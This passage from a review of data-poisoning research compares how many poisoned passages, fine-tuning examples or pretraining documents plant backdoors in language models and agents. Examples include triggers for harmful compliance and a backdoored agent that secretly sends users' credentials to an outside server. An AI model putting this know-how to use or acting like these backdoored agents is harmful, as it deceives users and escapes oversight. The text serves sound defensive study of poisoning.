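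The effect of reranking is less settled. Adding a reranker to Qian's system lowered the ASR from 57.5 to 46.8 percent. When Qian tuned the attack against the same reranker, the ASR recovered to 51.2 percent, though each passage took about three times as long to produce. PoisonedRAG's ASR fell much further in the tests of Nie and colleagues. That is surprising, because a black-box PoisonedRAG passage follows the wording of the question and then answers it, which is more or less what a reranker rewards. Another team should repeat Nie's test before anyone relies on it.

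Both studies report success rates, so they don't show how many more passages an unadapted attack would need. Planting more copies of a passage that the reranker ranks fortieth would probably not help. The attacker has to rewrite the passage, and the count may then be as low as before.

### Keyword search and the make-up of the store

Some systems combine embeddings with an older kind of search that matches words. The usual method, BM25, scores a passage by how often it contains the words of the question, and gives rare words more weight. A hybrid retriever mixes the two scores:

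score = α · (embedding score) + (1 − α) · (keyword score)

Thornton's *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested this on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attack uses a pair of documents, and both must reach the top five. An algorithm changes their words step by step to bring their embeddings closer to the target. With embeddings alone, 19 of 50 attacks (38 percent) succeeded. With a hybrid retriever, none did at any of three values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. Zero successes in 50 attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent.

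The protection weakened when Thornton tuned the poisoned documents for both scores at once. Between 20 and 44 percent of the attacks then succeeded, although he ran this test on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where the poisoned ones had less competition.

Hybrid search should do much less against an attacker who copies the wording of the question, since his passage then contains the question's keywords. In Qian's tests, adding keyword search lowered the ASR only from 57.5 to 52.3 percent. Whether keyword search alone is safer than embeddings also depends on how the attacker writes. Pereira and colleagues, whose poisoned passages open with a sentence that includes the question, found keyword search the most exposed of three retrievers, and switching from it to embeddings lowered the ASR by 7.3 points on average. Kumar and colleagues found keyword search safer, with an ASR of 0 to 1.1 percent,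 but their poison consisted of rewritten genuine passages that had no keyword advantage over the originals.

Thornton also compared two stores with different contents in a first test, with nine attacks on each. Both planted documents reached the top ten in four of the attacks on the security site and in all nine on a collection of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Although the Wikipedia collection was larger, it contains few texts about bypassing a login, so the planted documents had almost no competition there. The security site has thousands of posts on such subjects.

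Thornton nevertheless reports a success rate of zero on Wikipedia, because he also required the documents to stay hidden. He counted an attack as a failure if ordinary questions retrieved its documents at least 30 percent of the time, and on Wikipedia any question that touched on security tended to retrieve them. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the documents went unretrieved.

A second copy of the store can also help if the attacker can't write to it. Pereira and colleagues ran some of their tests with two databases holding the same genuine texts. Their regression, which estimates the effect of each setting with the others held constant, links the second database to an attack success rate (ASR) 4.4 points lower. Every genuine passage on the subject now appeared twice, so the poison had to compete with more relevant passages. When the attacker poisoned both databases, the ASR rose by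 6.2 points, enough to cancel the benefit, but the attacker had to insert each poisoned passage twice.

### Filters and votes

A defence can act on the question, the planted text or the retrieved passages. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question before the search so that it no longer matched the attacker's wording. The black-box attack success rate fell from 97 to 87 percent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 percent on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 percent on MS-MARCO. A passage close in meaning to the original question is usually close to the reworded one too. Removing duplicate texts had no effect, because the attacker's language model had written each passage separately.

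Screening new texts before they enter the store increases the number of passages an attacker must submit more predictably. If reviewers independently reject each poisoned passage with probability *r*, the attacker has to submit 1/(1 − *r*) passages on average for each one that gets in. Qian asked ten people with a background in language research to rate 600 documents. They flagged 57 percent of the passages from his version of PoisonedRAG, 15 percent of his own and 7 percent of the genuine ones. If every flagged passage were rejected, an attacker would have to submit about 2.3 PoisonedRAG passages, or 1.2 of Qian's, for each one that got in, and the store's owner would lose about one genuine document in 14.

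Kumar and colleagues designed a filter for the last stage. The system answers the question with all five retrieved passages, then answers it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. If the answer changes a lot or the model becomes more certain when one passage is missing, the filter removes that passage. No attack succeeded against the filter in tests on stores with 10 and 30 percent poison. The filter requires six answers per question instead of one, and the researchers had not yet tried it on PoisonedRAG passages.

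The paper also describes how to defeat the filter. If two retrieved passages make the same false claim, leaving out either one changes little, because the other still supports the false answer. The filter would then raise the number of poisoned passages an attacker needs from one to two. The paper didn't measure this, but PoisonedRAG's usual five agreeing passages should get through.

Voting makes the number of poisoned passages an attacker needs depend on *k* again. In this defence, the model answers the question once from each retrieved passage alone, and the system gives the most common answer. An attacker who wants to be sure of a majority needs three passages when *k* is five and six when *k* is ten. A single carefully argued passage can withstand many genuine texts when the model reads them together, but it loses that advantage when the model reads each text separately. Voting lowered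 the ASR of Qian's one-passage attack from 57.5 to 38.2 percent with five retrieved passages and to 31.4 percent with ten. One vote in five should rarely win, so the remaining successes probably come from questions on which the genuine passages gave differing answers or none. With keyword search and reranking added, the ASR was 21.3 percent, and each answer took 11 times as long.

Attackers who expect a defence may use more passages, but the numbers remain small. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses ten passages per question against a defended system, twice PoisonedRAG's usual five. For 100 questions, that comes to 1,000 passages in a store of 5.2 million texts, or 0.019 percent.

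### What a lower ASR can hide

A lower ASR doesn't show whether the replies without the attacker's answer are correct, wrong in a different way or refusals. The attacker may be content with either of the last two. For example, a company that wants to keep a product recall out of a chatbot's answers gains almost as much from a refusal as from a false denial, but the ASR counts the refusal as a failed attack.

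The attack success rate (ASR) can also overstate how often users would be misled, because a reply can contain both the attacker's answer and the correct one. In the retrieval-only test of Nie and colleagues on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 88 percent on GPT-4o, while 33 percent of the replies contained the correct answer. If both rates refer to the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies contained both answers, and a user might have noticed the conflict.

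Defences also have drawbacks that the ASR doesn't measure. When Kumar and colleagues combined their filter with a retriever trained to resist poison, at 30 percent poison, the filter removed enough correct passages to lower the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five from 31.8 to 27.4 percent.

Pereira and colleagues avoid some of these problems by classifying every reply as the attacker's answer, the correct answer or a refusal. They compared keyword search with embeddings and with a graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from replacing keyword search.

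| Retriever | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| Embeddings | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |

Users of the embedding-based retriever received more correct answers, although the graph-based retriever looks about twice as protective when judged only by attack success rate. More than half of the attacks that the graph-based retriever prevented ended in a refusal.

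## How many examples plant a behaviour in fine-tuning

A poisoned fine-tuning example only has to be in the training set, whereas a poisoned passage in a retrieval store has to outrank other passages every time someone asks the question. To poison a fine-tuning set, an attacker therefore needs enough examples to change the model's weights to the point where it learns the behaviour.

### How training ties a trigger to a response

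In a typical backdoor attack, each poisoned example pairs a request containing the trigger with the response the attacker wants. Each gradient step (an adjustment of the model's weights) on such an example makes that response slightly more likely. After enough steps, the trigger outweighs everything else in the request.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, use a much simpler model to work out which examples push hardest. Imagine a classifier that adds up a weight for each word or short phrase in a text, giving a total score *s*, and calls the text positive if *s* is high. The attacker submits a text that contains his trigger and labels it "positive". One training step then raises the trigger's weight by

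Δ*w* = η · *x* / (1 + e^*s*)

where *x* is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text and η is the learning rate, which scales every step. The push is strongest when the text looks negative (low *s*), and it shrinks as the classifier learns the association. A clean example without the trigger has *x* = 0, so it leaves the trigger's weight alone and only keeps the other weights where they should be.

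In a language model, all examples adjust the same weights, so clean data can interfere somewhat with the trigger. The simple model still shows why training on the poisoned examples many times, or with a high learning rate, can make up for having few of them. Developers use instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) because it works with few examples. According to *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), the same property lets a modest number of corrupted examples do harm.

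### Early results in counts and percentages

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the T5 language model on ten sets of about 500 examples each. They tried to make the models classify any text containing the trigger "James Bond" as positive. They tested this by inserting the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2 percent of the total, a model with three billion weights classified 92.8 percent of these texts as positive.

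Those 100 examples had false labels, which a human checker might notice. Using only correctly labelled examples, the team got 55.6 percent with 100, 71.6 percent with 200 and 77.6 percent with 400. An attacker who has to get past a label check may therefore need several times as many examples and still do worse.

The variety of tasks among the poisoned examples mattered as well as their number. In a second attack, the team tried to make the trigger ruin the model's output on every kind of task. They used 756 poisoned examples each time and varied only the number of training tasks these were spread across. With two tasks, the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop in an unpoisoned model. With 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points.

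Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned part of the 52,000-example set used to train Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Their trigger was a subject instead of a fixed phrase. In one attack, the model was to write negatively about Joe Biden whenever he came up. Poisoning 26 examples (0.05 percent) raised the share of negative responses from 0 to 26 percent. The share reached 40 percent with 52 examples (0.1 percent) and 44.5 percent with 520 (1 percent), and adding more poison beyond that made no difference.

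Many of the test questions, such as those asking for Biden's achievements, leave little room for a negative answer, which helps explain that low ceiling. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the poisoned responses, reached only 44 percent when the researchers explicitly told it to be negative. The effect also varied by subject. Poisoning with 520 examples raised the share of negative responses from 6 to 72 percent for OpenAI, but only from 10 to 32 percent for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to sway on a subject that its pretraining data covered at length.

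The other attack aimed to make the model add a pointless line to any Python program it wrote. It started to work when 0.5 percent of the fine-tuning set (260 examples) was poisoned. At 1 percent (520 examples), the model added the line to 39.6 percent of programs, and the rate levelled off at 2 percent (1,040 examples).

Poisoned preference data affects a language model indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from people's choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the language model to score highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger meant to make the model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or 50 in a set of 10,000, was enough to corrupt the reward model. The backdoor survived the reinforcement learning that followed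 only at higher rates, which they call "likely impractical". An attacker who can write responses into the fine-tuning set therefore seems to have an easier job than one who can only choose between them.

### From 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues note that the earlier studies did not test how the attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so those studies can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. The team therefore fine-tuned two models on sets of very different sizes, in addition to their pretraining runs.

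The first was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question and a three-word trigger with a harmful answer. For each of these, the researchers added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and filled the rest of the set with ordinary requests. They trained the model on the whole set once. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples.

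One of these models, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none that lacked it. When the researchers replaced the trigger with a similar phrase, the model still behaved properly 93 percent of the time. The refusals in the training set had presumably taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

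GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo on a simpler backdoor, answering an English question in German when the trigger follows it. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the largest.

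The range is wide enough that the number of poisoned examples needed could still rise modestly with the size of the set, especially since the team ran most settings only once at 100,000 examples. But if the poisoned fraction determined whether an attack worked, one that needs 50 examples in the smallest set would have needed 5,000 in the largest.

The learning rate had a much larger effect. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. Llama also needed more at lower rates. The developer picks the learning rate, usually without considering poisoning, and an outside attacker probably won't know it.

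The position of the poisoned examples also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when they were scattered at random, which an attacker can expect because developers normally shuffle their data. When they were placed at the end, 100 or more worked well but 20 did not. The attack needed more poisoned examples at the end after 10,000 harmless ones than after 1,000, so training on harmless data apparently made the model harder to poison. Poisoned examples at the end had little effect if the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many training schedules.

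Souly and colleagues are inconsistent about poison placed at the beginning of the fine-tuning data. They write in one passage that 20 poisoned examples are enough, and in another that early poison is mostly ineffective. This may be partly because the backdoor is erased if enough harmless examples follow.

### A hidden tool call takes about a thousand

Unlike the backdoors described so far, which change what a model writes, the one Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained in *SilentCall* changes what an agent does. An agent can issue tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as listing the user's files. The backdoored agent does what the user asked, but if the system date is in 2026, it also issues a tool call that sends the user's credentials to an outside server, without mentioning this in its reply.

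The researchers generated several thousand training conversations about software tasks and made two versions of each. The clean version is dated before 2026, while the poisoned version is dated 2026 and contains the extra command but is otherwise identical. With 3,181 examples of each kind, the backdoor fired on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests in both models they tested.

They then looked for the smallest number of poisoned examples that works, in 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if the attack success rate reached 90 percent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the set. Successes became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

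In these runs, the backdoor's success rate rises steadily with the number of poisoned examples, but not with the poison fraction. The backdoor took hold in 22 of the 48 runs with 25 to 35 percent poison, but in only 6 of the 17 with 35 to 45 percent. The steady rise with count agrees with what Souly and colleagues found at much lower fractions.

The threshold of about a thousand examples is not sharp. The researchers trained four models on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data, among other things. The attack success rates were 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent. The final training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, was almost the same in all four, so a developer watching it would have noticed nothing. An attacker with only one attempt would want many more poisoned examples than the minimum.

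Clean examples had little effect on whether the backdoor was planted, but they largely determined whether it stayed hidden. The next table covers the 63 successful runs. A backdoor counts as hidden if it fires on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Successful runs | Backdoor hidden | Median firing rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
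| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With few clean examples, the models learned to send the credentials regardless of the date. This changed roughly where clean and poisoned examples were equal in number. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoors stayed hidden, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. This limit matters to someone who builds a whole training set, but hardly to someone who slips examples into a large one.

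Pallakonda and colleagues assume an attacker who trains and publishes the model himself. He can generate a thousand poisoned conversations about as easily as a hundred. An outside contractor would have to get each example past a reviewer, so needing a thousand would be a serious obstacle.

### Why the counts differ tenfold

The hidden tool call took more than ten times as many examples as the switch to German. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect, so we can't attribute the gap to any one cause, but the other results help narrow down the possibilities. The table below adds the number of passes the model made through the training set.

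| Study and behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of the set | Passes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: trigger makes text "positive" | 100 | 2% | 10 | 92.8% |
| Yan and colleagues: negative about Biden | 52 | 0.1% | 3 | 40% |
| Yan and colleagues: extra line of code | 520 | 1% | 3 | 39.6% |
| Souly and colleagues: Llama answers harmful questions | 100 | 10% | 1 | 96% |
| Souly and colleagues: GPT-3.5 switches to German | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | 1 | over 80% |
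| Pallakonda and colleagues: hidden tool call | about 1,000 | 24–56% | 2 | at least 90% in many runs |

The number of poisoned examples needed can vary tenfold with the behaviour alone. Yan and colleagues used the same model and training recipe for both of their attacks, but needed 52 examples to get 40 percent negative responses and 520 to get the extra line into 40 percent of programs. They suggest that the line was hard to learn because it had nothing to do with the request and could go anywhere in the program. The hidden tool call is also unrelated to the request, and the model has to reproduce a specific command while still doing the user's task. Answering in German, by contrast, is something GPT-3.5 could already do.

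The type of trigger probably contributed as well. Souly and colleagues used three invented Latin-sounding words, which stand out in any prompt. In SilentCall, the model has to tell 2026 from 2025 in a line that every conversation contains. This explanation is a guess, because neither team tested the other's kind of trigger.

Differences in training also make the counts harder to compare. Wan and colleagues trained their model on its 100 examples ten times, for 1,000 exposures, while Llama was trained on each of its 100 only once. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes, the attack's success rate was 21.4 percent instead of 92.8. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth reduced it to 29.9 percent. These changes also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, by 4.5 and 8 percent respectively.

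Batch size, the number of examples that share one gradient step, doesn't obviously explain the gap. Each example had its own step in the German experiment, while 32 shared each step in SilentCall, but Souly and colleagues also used batches of 32 with Llama, where 100 poisoned examples were enough in about 31 steps. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, doesn't obviously explain it either. SilentCall used LoRA, but OpenAI's service may do the same.

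The effect of model size is unclear. In the "James Bond" attack, the model with three billion weights had more than twice the error rate of the one with 770 million. In Yan's code attack, the model with 13 billion weights resisted better than the one with seven billion. The choice between success thresholds of 80 and 90 percent makes a smaller difference, although one of the four runs on 2,000 examples reached 89 percent and would have passed at the lower threshold.

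I think the behaviour being planted is the most likely main cause, because it is the only factor for which a single study shows a gap of the right size with everything else held constant. A developer who wants to know how many poisoned examples a fine-tuning set can tolerate therefore can't take 50 or 100 as a general figure. Even 750 is the minimum for only one command, one trigger and one small model.

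### Removing the backdoor with more training

As with a retrieval store, screening raises the number of examples an attacker has to submit. Wan and colleagues discarded the 6.3 percent of examples that the model fit worst, which removed half of the 100 poisoned ones and cut the error rate from 92.8 to 35.2 percent. If poisoned examples get through, the developer can still train the behaviour away, though the amount of data needed varies widely.

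In their first test, Souly and colleagues trained Llama on the poisoned examples and the matching refusals, then on harmless, ordinary requests unrelated to the backdoor. After about 100,000 of these requests, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Corrective examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked far faster, and it took about as many of them to correct the model as it had taken poisoned examples to attack it. The team took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor, one trained on 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other on 180, and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably. From 100 onwards, the attack success rate stayed below 30 percent but did not reach zero.

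However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose their corrections to match. A developer would have good reason to train against harmful answers anyway, but little reason to train against an upload command he has never seen. A remaining ASR of 20 percent may also be enough for an attacker who can enter the trigger himself, since he can keep trying.

Backdoors may also be harder to remove from other models. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. They also suspect that OpenAI's service adjusts only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor planted through it easier to remove. In many cases no further training takes place. Someone who downloads a finished agent, as in the SilentCall scenario, normally runs it unchanged.

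## How many documents plant a behaviour in pretraining

Researchers can count the poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set one by one. Pretraining corpora are so much larger that early work gave the attacker a fixed share of the tokens instead. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, allowed him 0.1 percent in most of their experiments. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind CorruptRAG.)

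For the model in the NIST guide, which has 11 trillion training tokens, the attacker would have to supply 11 billion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about eight billion words, roughly four times as long as the copy of English Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues split into 21 million passages.

A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight to get the best model for a fixed amount of computation. If poisoning needs a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker following a model family from 600 million to 13 billion weights would also need more than twenty times as much poison.

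Zhang and colleagues could not test whether the effect of poisoned data depends on its share of the corpus or its absolute amount. They trained all their models, from 600 million to seven billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1 percent of the corpus always meant poisoning 100 million tokens.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues varied the size of the corpus across the 72 models they trained from scratch to test their gibberish backdoor. The models had 600 million, two billion, seven billion or 13 billion weights, and the team trained each size on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. This made eight combinations of model and corpus size, with between six billion and 260 billion tokens. The team ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds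 for each number of documents.

Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the corpus. After training, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 points by the end of training, well above the 50-point threshold. The table compares those 250 documents with the number needed to make up a fixed 0.1 percent of the training data, at 1,680 tokens per document.

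| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, 250 documents are about one six-hundredth of the 0.1 percent budget. The poisoned fraction shrinks by a factor of 22 from the top row to the bottom, but the effect stays about the same.

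Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a real dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. But the attack worked about equally well in the runs with half and double the data, where the team kept the model size the same and changed the amount of clean text fourfold. The backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500.

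The minimum is between 100 and 250 documents, and the result is less certain for models that train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The full training run of OLMo, the open model whose code Zhang and colleagues used, takes about two trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per weight for the version with seven billion weights. Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40 per weight, and reached that only with their smaller models. Their results make it likely that 250 documents would still be enough after two trillion tokens, but confirming this would take an experiment.

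### A more specific behaviour

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, because any random output will do, so Souly and colleagues also planted the switch from English to German during pretraining. To limit the number of full training runs, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison mixed in at rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on, and hardly at all on the rate at which they were mixed in.

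In another test, the researchers took checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Results were roughly the same with a fixed learning rate as with Pythia's original one, though the earliest checkpoint's were noisier at its original, higher rate.

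Each batch holds 1,024 sequences, so four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about sixteen times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish attack. An attacker would probably need far fewer if they were scattered across more batches. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the switch. They suspect that the number of gradient steps that include poison also matters, and a batch produces only one step however much poison it contains. Documents from the web end up spread over many batches, which helps the attacker.

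Clean training after the poison weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The team gave the last checkpoint five poisoned batches and then finished Pythia's normal training, about a thousand clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so batches 10 to 100 weakened it about as much as batches 100 to 1,000. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

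### What survives post-training

To test how post-training might affect the backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The success rate fell almost to zero within 250 gradient steps, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions. As in their test on GPT-3.5-turbo, they knew what the backdoor did and chose training examples to counter it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that poison survives post-training, but they do not claim this.

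Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic procedure, fine-tuning their poisoned models on helpful conversations and safe responses and then giving them preference training on the same data. They tested four behaviours, with poisoned documents making up 0.1 percent of the corpus for each. They wrote these documents as chats in the formats of five other models, because an attacker could not know which format the developer would use.

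| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | On up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the confidential prompt | Yes | Models above one billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

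The team also looked for the smallest dose of gibberish poisoning that survives. A share of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and 0.001 percent, or one million tokens in their corpus, still had a clear effect. They also tried 0.0001 percent, or 100,000 tokens, but don't report a clear effect at that dose. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues total 420,000 tokens, which is between these two doses. It therefore remains open whether the best-known backdoor in this research would still work in a finished product, and the differences between the two teams' documents add to the uncertainty.

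In pretraining, 100 million tokens of poison caused no measurable increase in unsafe answers, whereas in fine-tuning, 100 poisoned examples made Llama comply with harmful requests 96 percent of the time. The trigger did often make the pretrained models ramble incoherently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received only about 5 percent of OLMo's full training, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, which a stronger model might manage.

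Both teams' results would also make sense if the survival of a planted behaviour depended less on how much post-training a developer does than on whether any of it contradicts that behaviour. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests with safe responses, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. The German questions with English answers countered the language switch just as directly. Ordinary post-training data contains nothing about an unknown trigger that produces gibberish, and little about whether one brand of printer is better than another. Neither team tested this explanation by itself.

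### A backdoor in a finished agent

Getting a model to issue an unauthorised command is harder than getting it to produce gibberish, because the model has to produce a particular string of text, and a developer will train an agent extensively on how to issue commands. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. It then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. This training used about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

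The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. An employee's ordinary request can include such a path, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the agent is in use.

The next table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three random seeds, for a single attempt (Pass@1) and for at least one success in 32 attempts (Pass@32).

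| Weights | Path trigger, Pass@32 | Path trigger, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7 percent figure falls to about 51 percent for a single attempt, which is still high for a command that nobody asked for. The rare string works much less often, with a Pass@1 of 1.8 percent and a Pass@32 of 10.5 percent. If the attempts were independent, that Pass@1 would give a Pass@32 of about 44 percent. The backdoor must therefore fire repeatedly on a small group of prompts and never on most of the others. An attacker who can place the string in only one kind of document may find that it never works there.

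Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the path trigger, the largest model had a Pass@32 of 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Straight after pretraining, the average was only 30.2 percent, ranging from 1.3 to 85.0 percent between seeds. The researchers attribute this to the model not yet having learned the chat format. A developer who tested for the backdoor at the end of pretraining could easily have concluded that the poison had failed.

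The agents also showed little sign of the backdoor in normal use. They issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on tasks without the trigger, and agents built from clean corpora never issued it. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of the unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks.

The way the poison was written made a large difference at the same budget. The results above come from ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the researchers wrote the poison as example conversations instead, the largest model's Pass@32 fell from 92.7 to 3.2 percent with the path trigger, and from 10.5 to zero with the rare string. They think that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a learned pattern of response, but not a belief about the world. Zhang and colleagues wrote their documents as conversations, so a more skilful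 attacker may need a smaller budget than theirs.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. Filtering is harder in such cases because no document has to demonstrate the behaviour.

### Whether the agent backdoor has a constant count

The agent study reports that 50,000 poisoned documents equal 0.01 percent of the corpus, which works out at about 200 tokens each. The full dose of 0.1 percent was therefore around 500,000 documents. The researchers also tested smaller doses, with only one seed each. In those runs, they trained the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models on smaller corpora, roughly in proportion to model size. The table shows Pass@32 for the rare string after all post-training.

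| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The three figures in the bottom row are not similar, as they should be if the number of poisoned documents determined success. If the fraction did, they should fall from left to right, because 50,000 documents make up 0.07 percent of the smallest corpus and only 0.01 percent of the largest, but they don't. The figures also don't rise steadily with model size, as the results at 0.1 percent did.

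Chance could easily account for this. At the full dose, three runs of the largest model that differed only in seed ended between 3.8 and 20.0 percent. The middle model reached 20.8 percent here with 50,000 poisoned documents, but no more than 9.4 percent in any of its runs with about 500,000 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. A tenth of the poison is very unlikely to work better for the attacker in general. The gap between 1.4 and 0.8 percent for the largest model is six prompts out of a thousand, and the researchers attribute it to noise.

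These runs are therefore not evidence for or against a constant count, but they do show that 250 documents are not enough for every pretraining attack. None of the runs with 250 documents produced the command after post-training, with either trigger. Part of the reason may be that 250 of these documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. But 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the gibberish attack, and the largest model still issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 attempts. There was a similar gap in fine-tuning, where the hidden tool call needed more than ten times as many examples as the switch to German.

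The number of documents needed for the more dangerous path trigger is even less certain. The trigger had no effect with 2,500 documents in the two smaller models, and the researchers tried no amount between that and the full 0.1 percent. In the largest model, they tried only 250 documents, which failed, and about 500,000, which worked on nearly every prompt, so the minimum could be anywhere in that range.

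Because success rose with model size at a fixed dose, the researchers expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The three models in the main experiment all trained on the same corpus, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus can explain the rise. However, the smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per weight and the largest on 25, which might also have had an effect. Three sizes, all far below those of commercial models, are thin support for the prediction. If the poisoned share matters for this behaviour, 0.1 percent of a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would be about 55 million documents of this length.

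### False beliefs and medical misinformation

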